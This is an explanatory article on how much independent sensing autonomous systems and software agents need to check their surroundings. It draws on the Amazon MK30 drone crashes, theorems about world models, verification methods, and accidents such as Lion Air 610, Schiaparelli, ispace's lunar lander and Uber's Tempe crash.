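# How much independent sensing autonomous AI agents need to verify the environments they act in

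## What does it mean for a machine to check its surroundings independently?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions based on information about its surroundings. Examples include delivery drones, driverless cars and software agents, which are programs in which a language model runs commands, edits files and reads the results. These systems work only from instrument readings or messages, which can mislead them if an instrument breaks, software misreads a good measurement, or someone deliberately feeds in false data. Engineers guard against this with independent sensing, giving the system a second source of information that reaches it by another route so that it can compare the two. Extra sources add weight and cost, and designers disagree about how many a system needs.

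Two Amazon delivery drones crashed in Oregon in December 2024 because of a choice about how they checked their surroundings. Most of the terms in this section come from that case.

### Two drones that shut down in the air

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone lands with no pilot at the controls. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, describes two crashes during testing near Pendleton, Oregon, on December 16, 2024. One drone dropped its package at a dummy house, flew back to an asphalt pad and began to land. At 217 feet it cut power to its propellers and fell. Four minutes later a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet.

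The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates aviation accidents in the United States, gives the firmest account of the cause. Its record for one of the two aircraft, copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, lists the probable cause as an improper altitude indication, which came from a recent software update and led to a loss of engine power in flight. The NTSB told the New York Post that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down," according to DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025).

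The detail about the sensor comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters also reviewed NTSB documents. The MK30 carried a lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. The lidar gave faulty readings, and the software update had made it more prone to errors in rain. Bloomberg reported that both drones were flying through light rain.

Whether it rained is disputed. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's copy lists visual flight conditions, but these don't rule out light rain. An official finding therefore supports the false altitude and the software update, but what triggered the lidar error remains uncertain. Rain is not the only possible cause of such errors, since Amazon wrote that dust around Phoenix sometimes interfered with one of its altitude sensors.

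The evidence about a missing backup is weaker because it comes from people Bloomberg did not name. The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, also used lidar, but it had squat switches as well, two metal prongs on its underside that the ground pushed in when the aircraft touched down. One of Bloomberg's sources said the MK27's navigation system confirmed a landing when two of its three sensors agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30, and three people familiar with the matter said a backup of this sort might have prevented the crashes. The NTSB did not mention the switches in its probable cause.

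Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that swapping one system for another would have prevented a past accident. She said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and now used multiple sensor inputs so that a faulty lidar reading could not cause an accident, but she declined to describe how.

Kudrna has a point, because nobody has flown an MK30 with squat switches in the same conditions as that morning. But the repair she describes adds a second source for the same fact, so Amazon seems to accept the need for one and to dispute only whether it should be a squat switch. The most likely innocent reason for removing the switches is also only a partial explanation. One source suggested that Amazon removed them because the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet, whereas the MK27 could land in a customer's yard. But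 the MK30 still lands at its base, and the first of the two drones was landing there when it fell.

Amazon paused deliveries in January 2025. In a statement carried by GeekWire, it denied that the crash was the primary reason and said it uses the closed test range to push aircraft past their limits. Deliveries resumed that spring after changes to the altitude sensing, more than 5,000 test flights and approval by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*. In 2026 Amazon reported nearly 6,000 deliveries a day, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. At that rate, a sensing error that occurs once in a million flights would occur about twice a year.

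### The terms, from the drone's case

A system's *environment model* is whatever it currently treats as true of its surroundings. Just before each fall, the MK30's model wrongly placed the aircraft on the ground. A model can be implicit in what a system does, rather than stored as a map or a list of facts. A program that cuts the motors because the height reads zero is treating the aircraft as landed, even if its memory contains no record of a landing.

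A *sensor* is any source of readings about the environment, such as the lidar or either of the MK27's switches. A reading is distinct from the software's interpretation of it. A lidar may correctly detect light reflected from something very close, and the error may occur only when a program classifies that object as the ground. The NTSB blamed a software update, which suggests that the fault on December 16 lay at least partly in the interpretation.

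For this reason, engineers often count channels rather than sensors. A *channel* is a complete path from a sensor through processing to a conclusion, and it can work without the other channels. On the MK30, one channel ran from the lidar through the altitude software to the conclusion that the aircraft had landed. A squat switch can have its own very short channel, in which pressing the prong changes the state of a circuit to indicate that the aircraft is down.

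*Redundancy* means having more than one source for the same fact. *Diversity* is redundancy between sources that work on different principles, such as a laser and a contact switch. FAA documents quoted by Bloomberg describe the MK30 drone as having redundancy for critical systems. That description would fit a drone with three identical lidars or one with a lidar and a contact switch.

*Voting* means accepting a value when enough sources agree. According to Bloomberg's source, the MK27 uses a two-out-of-three vote.

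| Situation | Lidar | First switch | Second switch | Votes for "landed" | Motors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the air, lidar wrong | ground | out | out | 1 | keep running |
| On the ground, one switch jammed | ground | in | out | 2 | stop |
| In the air, mud holding both switches in | air | in | in | 2 | stop |

The top row shows how the December accident would have gone on a working MK27, if the source described the rule correctly. The two switches outvote the lidar, and the drone keeps flying. The middle row shows why the rule requires two votes. If it required three, a single jammed switch could keep the propellers turning on the ground. In the bottom row, the rule fails because the two switches are alike. One patch of mud can disable both, and they then outvote a correct lidar reading.

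*Fusion*, unlike voting, combines readings from several sensors into one environment model, often by a weighted average. Suppose a drone's lidar reads 0 feet while its pressure altimeter, which estimates height from air pressure, reads 217. An equal average gives 108.5 feet. If the designers give the lidar nine times as much weight because it is more precise near the ground, the average is 21.7 feet. The drone is at neither height, but the rest of the software receives one plausible number and no longer has the disagreement, which was the only sign of trouble. Well-designed fusion therefore compares the readings before blending them.

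### Independent of what?

An *independent check* is a second reading that reaches the system by a different route, so that whatever corrupts the first won't necessarily corrupt the second. Independence is relative to a particular cause of error. A camera and a lidar are independent with respect to a bug in the lidar's software, but much less so with respect to thick fog, which can impair both.

A second, identical lidar probably would not have saved the drones. Two lidars of the same type, on separate aircraft with the same software update and in the same weather, falsely indicated a landing within four minutes of each other. If both had been on one drone, they would very likely both have indicated that it was on the ground, and a voting rule would have counted this as confirmation. This is a common-cause failure, where one flaw makes several sources wrong at once. A duplicate lidar does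 protect against faults that affect only one unit, such as a cracked lens or a loose cable, but the evidence suggests neither drone had that kind of fault.

A switch might have helped because neither of the reported factors, rain and a change to the lidar software, could have pushed in its metal prong 217 feet above the taxiway. Switches can also fail by bending, sticking, or sinking into soft grass without closing, but those failures have no particular reason to coincide with a false lidar reading. The switch would have helped only if the landing logic had been written to wait for it.

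Human operators can also fail to use an independent sensor. A radio altimeter times the return of radio waves from the surface, so it can expose an error in an altimeter that works by air pressure. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an accident in which a helicopter crew flew above the maximum altitude for their route. The helicopter's radio altimeter was correctly reading 278 feet, but there is no indication that the pilots referred to it, so they got no check from having redundant and diverse sensors.

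### A message is a reading too

A software agent has no lidar, but it also relies on sensor readings. Suppose a user asks an agent to write some figures to a file. The agent issues the command and gets back the line "file saved". That line is a sensor reading, and it can be false, as the drone's altitude was. A program prints it under whatever conditions its programmer chose, which may be when it hands the data over for storage, before anything reaches the disk. The program may also have written to a different folder from the one the user meant, or the file may be empty.

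Opening the file gives the agent a second reading, and a better one because it shows the contents. How independent that reading is depends on how the agent opens the file. If it uses the tool that saved the file, and that tool keeps a copy in memory, both readings come through the same channel, and the agent may see the copy and learn nothing about the disk. Listing the folder with a different program shares less with the first reading, and using another computer to fetch the file shares less still. Rereading "file saved" in the transcript only repeats the first reading, as does asking the language model whether it saved the file when it has nothing new to look at.

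Bloomberg notes that engineers often remove parts they consider redundant to save cost and weight, and a squat switch adds both. Software agents have an advantage here because reading back a small file usually takes a fraction of a second and adds no weight.

### Before the action and after it

A system can check its environment before it acts, to see whether the conditions for the action hold, and afterwards, to see whether the action had its intended effect. Software engineers call the second a postcondition check. The two kinds of check fail in different ways.

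A check made beforehand can be out of date by the time a machine acts on it. Amazon's ground crews scan the area around a delivery base from rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. At Tolleson, Arizona, on October 1, 2025, they made the morning scan at about 6:58 and found nothing in the way. According to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), an unofficial copy of the NTSB's factual record, a mobile crane had arrived at a nearby site at 5:30, and its crew raised it between 7:30 and 8:00, to about 197 feet by the operator's estimate. The drones' planned route ran at about 200 feet. One MK30 drone hit the crane at 9:49, and another hit it at about 9:58. The rooftop scan was about as independent of the aircraft's own sensors as a check can be, and nothing in the record suggests that the crews missed a raised crane, but the scan was almost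 three hours old when the first drone hit.

The second drone left the base at 9:56, about seven minutes after the first collision. The record does not include when Amazon learned of that collision. Still, checking how the first flight had ended would also have provided a fresh check of the second drone's route. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, an American pilots' group, drew a similar lesson. FLYING quotes its view that two drones hitting the same obstacle within minutes points to a systemic problem.

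A check beforehand can also cover the wrong thing. In a test at Pendleton in February 2025, Amazon's staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above a hovering MK30. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the MK30 detected the drone above it, descended and struck the cart below. After stopping on the ground, it made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and came down again. The NTSB does not explain the climb, so a false reading may not have been involved.

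The December landing test was both a check on whether the descent had worked and a precondition for stopping the motors. Because the shutdown depended on the test, the error was fatal. Once the propellers were off at 217 feet, even a perfect altitude reading a moment later could not have saved the aircraft.

How useful a late check is therefore depends on whether the system can undo what it has done. An agent that receives the message "file saved" and moves on to other work can open the file an hour later, find it empty and save it again. But if the agent relies on that message and deletes the only other copy, it can't undo the mistake, like the drone, and needed to open the file before the deletion.

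## Does an agent need a model of its environment, and must that model be checked?

An agent that keeps no model of its environment has no model to check. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued for something close to this kind of agent in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). He held that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from tight loops of sensing and acting, without a stored map. Such a robot might drive forward until it bumps into something, then back up, turn and drive on. If someone moves a chair, the robot has no map to correct, and it turns when it bumps into the chair in its new place.

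An advantage of the design is that it stores no picture that could go out of date, as the rooftop scan at Tolleson did. But a robot that backs away when its bumper closes still has an implicit model of its environment, and a jammed bumper makes that model false.

A robot without a stored model also has less to test a reading against. If the altitude reading on one of the MK30s jumped from 217 feet to zero within a second, a program that had stored the previous height could reject the new one, since an object dropped from 217 feet needs about 3.7 seconds to reach the ground. If the reading instead fell slowly as the drone descended, this comparison would not reveal an error. Independent readings therefore seem, if anything, more important for a robot that has no stored model.

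### Proofs that a capable agent must have a model

Conant and Ashby (1970), writing two decades before Brooks, claimed to prove in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that a model is necessary. Their regulator is anything that keeps a system in order, such as a control tower handling the aircraft around an airport. The state of the system and the regulator's action together determine the outcome. They called a regulator optimal when its outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator has exactly one response to each state of the system.

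To prove this, suppose that in one state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. Shifting some probability toward whichever outcome is already more common would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and a designer can drop all but one of them. This leaves a rule that assigns an action to each state, which Conant and Ashby count as a model of the system.

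This is a weak sense of "model". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the rule could assign the same action to every state, and would then contain no information about the system. Low entropy is also a poor measure of success, since a drone that crashes on every flight has perfectly predictable outcomes. The bigger problem for sensing is that the proof lets the regulator base its action on the system's true state, whereas a real regulator has only its readings.

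Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that the 1970 theorem doesn't easily extend beyond its restricted setting. They prove instead that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to sensory input. An observer might be able to interpret a working bumper robot this way, but that interpretation doesn't help the robot notice when its bumper has jammed.

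More recent theorems use a stricter notion of model. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied agents that keep making good decisions under a very large set of changes to their environment, such as added noise or a constant shift in some quantity. They proved that anyone who knew such an agent's decision rule under each change could reconstruct a causal model of the environment, meaning a model of which quantities influence which others and how. The reconstruction is exact if the agent is optimal. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

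The theorem holds for almost all decision problems in which the best decision depends on the environment but doesn't alter it. This condition suits an image-labeling program better than a drone, whose decisions move it around. Richens and Everitt also let the agent have a separate decision rule for each change, which amounts to assuming that the agent knows which change has occurred, but an agent isn't notified when its lidar starts misreading after a software update.

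Richens and colleagues studied agents that do act on their environment. They prove that one can recover the world's transition probabilities from an agent's choices alone if the agent pursues goals made up of several steps in order and succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent. Transition probabilities are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The proof assumes that the world has finitely many states and unchanging rules, that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and that the agent always knows which state it is in.

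A robot gripper shows how the recovery works. Suppose someone offers the robot two ways to satisfy one goal. It can press a left button and then succeed in at most 60 of 100 grasps, or press a right button and then succeed in more than 60. A competent robot whose grasp works 70% of the time presses the right button. If the person repeats the offer with higher and higher thresholds, the robot switches to the left button at about 70. The switching point reveals the robot's success rate, even if that number appears nowhere in its program.

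The recovered probability differs from the true value P by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Take n = 101 and δ = 0.1. A transition that happens 90% of the time then comes out within about 4.5 percentage points. One that happens once in a thousand times comes out within about 0.47 percentage points, which is nearly five times its own size, so the guarantee is compatible with an agent that treats it as impossible. Rare events are what a designer of safety checks worries about most, and a highly competent agent need not have learned them.

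Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent with only immediate goals needs no model of its environment, so Brooks's simplest robots may not need one. For agents with longer goals, the case against Brooks looks strong. In a simulated world of 20 states and 5 actions, the team recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, even from agents that failed some goals completely.

### Knowing the rules without knowing the position

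These recent theorems concern an agent's model of how the world works, which can be right even when the agent is wrong about the world's current state. A flawless model of flight, including the fact that an aircraft falls when its propellers stop, would not have kept the MK30 from falling on December 16, because the error was about whether it was in the air. Richens and colleagues exclude errors of this kind by assuming that the agent fully observes its state, which they list as a limitation. They add that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) contains a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

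In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removed the assumption of full observation. The paper found that even if every state of the world produces the same reading, an observer can recover the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that does well enough at its goals.

The goals explain this odd result. Cifuentes defines them by the true states of the world and gives them no deadline. The agent can meet them by moving at random, as long as it first works out which of two goals random movement is more likely to satisfy. It can even reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals concern readings instead of true states, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. An agent can therefore have an accurate model of the rules without knowing where it is, and a better model of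 the rules wouldn't help it find out.

### When two situations look the same

Reasoning can't replace a missing reading. If two states of the world produce the same readings but call for different actions, any fixed procedure the agent applies to those readings will give the same action in both states, and that action will be wrong in at least one of them.

| True state | Lidar | Second lidar with the same fault | Squat switch | Right action |
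|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 0 feet | 0 feet | in | stop the motors |
| In the air, lidar wrong | 0 feet | 0 feet | out | keep them running |

Probabilities can help an agent choose the action with the lowest expected loss, but that action can still be wrong. Suppose that when a drone's lidar reads zero, the drone is in the air one time in 10,000. Count a needless minute of spinning propellers on the ground as a loss of 1 and a fall as a loss of 50,000. Always stopping the motors at a zero reading then has an average loss of 5, while never stopping them has an average loss of about 1. Never stopping them is the better rule, even though it is the wrong action in 9,999 of every 10,000 cases. It prevents rare falls by accepting frequent small errors, and the drone still can't tell whether it is on the ground or in the air.

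Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, multiplies the odds between two states before a reading by the ratio of how likely each state was to produce that reading. If both states were equally likely to produce it, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The second lidar in the table therefore can't help detect this fault, but the squat switch is enough to distinguish the two states.

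The argument has limits that matter in practice. "The same readings" must include everything the agent remembers, since a height recorded a second earlier can distinguish two states that look alike now. The agent can also act to get a new reading. If a drone reduced its thrust slightly, an accelerometer would register the loss of lift in the air but not on the ground, where the pad would take up the weight.

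An agent that can't tell which state it is in can sometimes succeed by trying both actions. Cifuentes gives a world with two states that look identical, where reaching the goal takes one action in the first state and another in the second. An agent with a fixed response to each reading never reaches the goal, but one that picks actions at random eventually does. This works because a wrong move does no harm and there is no deadline. A drone that tried stopping its motors in the air would crash before it could try the other action.

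Language-model agents face the same difficulty with ambiguous messages. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) attached a separate program to a language model to do the Bayesian arithmetic. The program keeps a probability for every possible hidden state, and the language model uses those probabilities to choose its action, without seeing the raw history. In two simulated tasks, this arrangement earned more reward and gave better-calibrated probabilities than the language model alone.

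One of the tasks was the Tiger problem, a standard test in which an agent must open one of two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and can accept a penalty to listen first. Listening helps because the sounds differ, on average, with the tiger's position. But Chattopadhayay and Halder gave the program a model of how often each state produces each reading. If that model is wrong, the program can calculate correctly and still be far too confident in its conclusion. Suppose a program starts with even odds and assumes that a lidar falsely reads zero once in a million readings in the air. After one reading of zero, it puts the odds of having landed at a million to one. If an update has raised the actual rate of false zeros to one in a hundred, the odds should be only a hundred to one.

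### How little sensing a task can need

An agent does not have to sense everything. The roboticists Steven LaValle and Jason O'Kane have studied how few sensors a task requires. For example, a robot with only a compass and a contact sensor can find its position in a rectangular room without measuring any distances. It drives east until it touches a wall, then north until it touches another, and is then in the north-east corner, wherever it started.

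In "Localization with Limited Sensing" (2007), O'Kane and LaValle extended this sort of reasoning to any room with straight walls and no free-standing obstacles, given a correct map. They found a method for a robot with a compass and a contact sensor to locate itself. They also proved that no method exists if the compass is replaced with a sensor that measures only how far the robot has turned. The two robots have the same number of sensors, so success depends on whether the readings distinguish the possibilities that the robot must tell apart to do the task.

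Minimal designs like these have no redundancy, however. The corner-finding robot needs its map, compass and contact sensor all to be right. If a stray box stops it halfway along its eastward run, it will mistake the box for the wall and finish in the wrong place, because it has no other reading to check against. The least sensing that suffices when everything works is therefore a lower limit. Detecting a false reading takes more, and separate theorems address how much more.

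In "Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control" (2023), Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues calculated upper bounds on how well any controller can perform with a given sensor. Suppose two states are equally likely and call for different actions. If they produce identical readings, no controller can be right more than half the time. If the sensor identifies the state correctly 80% of the time, whichever state it is, no controller can be right more than 80% of the time. They used information theory to get comparable bounds for harder tasks, including catching a falling object and avoiding obstacles with a noisy depth sensor.

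Such a bound is useful because it applies even to software that hasn't been written yet. If the ceiling is 80% and the job requires 99%, engineers need a different sensor, because improving the controller won't close the gap. But the bound depends on a description of how the sensor behaves, so if the sensor starts to fail in an unexpected way, the real ceiling may be much lower than the calculated one.

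### Proving good choices or proving good outcomes

Engineers who want to prove that an autonomous system is safe must decide what the proof should take for granted. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) take the system's beliefs for granted. They work with agents whose high-level decisions come from a separate program that stores explicit statements such as "there is an obstacle ahead". They prove that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, which is weaker than proving that nothing bad ever happens.

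In model checking, a computer works through every possible run of a program. Dennis gives a small example in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. An agent has two rules, which are to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and to follow a path if it believes there is one. Each belief can be present or absent, so there are four cases. If the agent holds both beliefs and its rules have the wrong priority, it keeps driving toward the obstacle. An exhaustive search always covers this case, which a tester could easily miss.

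The method does not check whether the agent's beliefs are true. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees concern the system's decisions and not its external effects. A landing program that stops the motors only when it believes the aircraft is down would pass, even though a false belief could make it stop them at 217 feet. They argue that a proof about the real world has to rest on assumptions about how the world behaves, and that these tend to get lost in the details of a large simulation. They think it's better to prove less and keep the assumptions visible. That is a fair reason to verify decisions separately, but somebody else still has to ensure that the beliefs are true.

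"Guaranteed safe AI", a proposal that David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof covers outcomes, so it would rule out a fall as well as a bad decision, but it holds only to the extent that the world model is accurate.

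The obvious objection is that someone must then validate the world model, and nobody has a general method for doing so. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) identifies the same difficulty, though it doesn't discuss this proposal. Many autonomous systems must keep a simplified representation of their environment, and it isn't clear how to verify that this representation is correct. Designers also can't model conditions they haven't thought of. On this view, the proof moves uncertainty from the system into the model without reducing it much.

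Supporters reply that the model can be cautious instead of exact. If it allows for any wind up to some limit, the proof holds for all such winds, and nobody has to predict the wind. The model doesn't have to be complete either. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a model has to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. Supporters also propose comparing the model with observations while the system runs, and switching to a safe fallback when the two disagree.

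Dennis describes a small working version of that last idea. Her example is a cruise-control program with four possible beliefs, including that the driver is braking and that the driver is accelerating. Checking it against every combination and sequence of beliefs took 32 minutes and 17 seconds. Assuming that drivers never press both pedals at once and that they accelerate only when it is safe cut the time to 8 minutes and 22 seconds. To see what happens when the assumptions fail, she removed the program's power to override an unsafe driver. The altered program still passed the proof that relied on the assumptions, although it was no longer correct in general. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, a runtime monitor, which watches the system in operation, detected the broken assumption and raised a warning.

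This answers part of the objection, since a false assumption can be detected. Choosing how the system should respond to the warning is a separate problem. Leahy and colleagues note that a monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened but can't determine whether the car should brake earlier or stop altogether. The choice was easier for the MK30 because keeping the propellers turning would have allowed more time.

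A monitor is also limited by the data it receives. On the MK30, a monitor that received only the lidar's altitude would have compared a reading of zero with a model in which landing drones reach zero. It would have detected no error unless that reading came implausibly fast.

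## What has happened when machines acted on a false picture of the world?

Aircraft, spacecraft and test cars record their sensor readings and what their software computed from them, so investigators can often work out where an error began after an accident. Sometimes a sensor produced a wrong number and the software used it. In other cases the software had the right number but discarded or misinterpreted it. Whether another independent sensor would have prevented the accident depends largely on which of these happened.

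### Acting on one reading

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner has a control function called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down when the aircraft meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle. An angle-of-attack sensor measures that angle with a small vane on the side of the nose that turns with the airflow.

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack vane that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automated flight-control system, repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots kept pulling it back up. About 13 minutes after take-off, the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that a similar malfunction brought down another 737 MAX in Ethiopia five months later, killing 157 people. Regulators then grounded the model.

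Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. One of them, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, was that Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on a single angle-of-attack sensor. The aircraft had a second sensor on the other side of its nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. The software could have detected the error without extra hardware by comparing the two sensors' readings, which differed by about 21 degrees.

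Boeing's revised software compares the two vanes and keeps MCAS off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It can't identify which vane is wrong, but it doesn't need to, because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. A third vane would allow the software to reject a reading that disagreed with the other two, but on XL Airways Flight 888T in 2008, the aircraft's computers rejected the working vane because it disagreed with two frozen ones.

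Boeing also counted on the pilots as a check. Following official guidance, it assumed they would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, but the Lion Air crew took longer. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) reports that nobody had told them how to respond quickly to this kind of malfunction. The previous crew had met the same fault and used the checklist for a runaway stabilizer, a tail surface that moves without a pilot's command. Investigators found that nobody had recorded this in the aircraft's log, where it would have warned the next crew before take-off.

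Some medical devices also act on a single sensor. An automated insulin pump adjusts doses based on readings from a glucose sensor worn on the skin. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give false low readings. The warning covered about three million sensors in the United States, all from one production line. Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths worldwide potentially linked to the fault.

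The fault could affect automated insulin pumps, because several work with the Libre 3 Plus. A pump that received a false low reading would reduce insulin for someone who needed it. It has not been established whether this hurt anyone. The examples of harm in Abbott's warning involved people's own decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin, and Abbott did not break down its figures by pump use.

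A second sensor from the same production line might have the same flaw. A finger-prick test would be a better check because it uses a separate device and a fresh drop of blood. But a pump can't do this test itself, so the check depends on the wearer noticing that something is wrong.

### An impossible height that the software accepted

Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander, reached Mars in October 2016. About three minutes after it entered the atmosphere, its parachute opened and the lander began to rotate faster than engineers had expected. Its inertial measurement unit, which measures rotation, reached the top of its range. According to an ESA statement quoted by Lakdawalla (2016), the unit stayed there for about one second.

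That second caused a lasting error because the software worked out which way the lander was pointing by adding up its measured rotation over time. If the measured rate is wrong by 100 degrees per second for one second, the calculated direction will be wrong by 100 degrees and stay wrong after the sensor recovers.

The lander also had a radar altimeter, which worked correctly. A radar measures distance along its beam, so the software has to correct for the beam's tilt to get a height:

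height = measured distance × cos(tilt from vertical).

Suppose a lander's radar beam points straight down and measures 4,000 metres, which is the correct height. If the software assumes the lander is tilted by 120 degrees, and so partly upside down, it calculates a height of minus 2,000 metres. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* explains that Schiaparelli's software combined good radar readings with the wrong orientation and calculated a height below ground level.

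The lander then released its parachute early, fired its thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, and switched on the systems meant for the surface. It was still about 3.7 kilometres up, and it fell for 34 seconds before hitting the ground at an estimated 540 km/h.

Schiaparelli's test for switching off its thrusters made the height error worse. Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing* describes a rule that used height and vertical speed to decide whether the lander had little enough energy left to drop safely. A negative height gave a negative potential energy, which immediately met the threshold. The software had no effective check for impossible heights, such as one below ground while the lander was hanging from its parachute.

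A second, identical motion sensor would probably not have helped. Spaceflight Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks on ExoMars descent* reports that the inquiry concluded the measured rotation was real, so a duplicate would probably have reached the same limit. A sensor with a wider range could have measured the rotation, but the data already on board were enough to reveal the error. BBC News' *Schiaparelli* reports that investigators thought the lander could still have landed safely with other checks in place.

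Such a check would need to do more than reject the negative number, because the lander still needed a height estimate to land. For example, the lander could have estimated its height from the radar distance, on the assumption that it was hanging roughly upright. The inquiry made recommendations for ESA's next Mars lander, but ESA ended its partnership with Russia on that mission before launch, so that lander never tested them in flight.

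### A correct reading that the software rejected

A plausibility check can also cause a crash. On April 26, 2023, Japan time, the Japanese company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft on the Moon. The lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres. Near the landing site, it crossed a crater rim where the ground dropped about 3 kilometres, so its measured altitude rose sharply.

The altitude sensor's measurement was correct, but it differed from the software's own estimate by more than the designers had allowed for. The software treated the sensor as faulty and ignored it from then on. By the scheduled landing time, about 1:43, the lander was upright and descending at less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown. Its software put the altitude at zero, but the true altitude was about 5 kilometres, according to ispace (2023). At 1 metre per second, the rest of the descent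 would have taken about 83 minutes, but the lander ran out of fuel and fell.

The company had included the filter to protect the lander against a broken altimeter. A similar filter might have saved the Amazon drones if their altitude reading had jumped to zero within a second. Such filters are designed on the assumption that the system's own estimate is more reliable than a surprising measurement, which was false over the crater rim.

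A second altimeter would have helped ispace's lander only if the software had compared the two altimeters' readings with each other. A radar that worked independently of the laser rangefinder would have measured the same jump of about 3 kilometres, and if the software had compared each reading with its own estimate, it would have rejected both. Agreement between the two readings would have been strong evidence that the height of the ground had really changed, because two different instruments are unlikely to fail by the same amount at the same moment.

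The lander could also have checked its altitude estimate against the lack of contact with the ground. A craft at zero altitude should have landed, so every further second of descent was evidence that the estimate was wrong. A rule to reconsider rejected readings when an expected touchdown did not happen could have brought the rangefinder back into use, if enough fuel was left to finish the descent.

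Better testing might have exposed the problem before launch. ispace moved the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new approach. The company said it would change the software and widen the range of simulations.

ispace's second lander also crashed, in June 2025, and ispace (2025) traced the crash to an anomaly in the rangefinder, so relying more heavily on the rangefinder would not have fully solved the problem. A landing system has to handle both a faulty altimeter and unexpected terrain, and with only one altimeter it may not be able to tell which it has encountered.

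### The person whom Uber's software kept reclassifying

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The system reported no sensor failure, and its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

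| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
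| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. That left it with a single position, which isn't enough to determine movement. Two positions a second apart would have shown that the woman was crossing the road. The software also never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

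The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the delay, the system was supposed to verify the hazard or the operator was to take over. Until about a second before impact, the operator was looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

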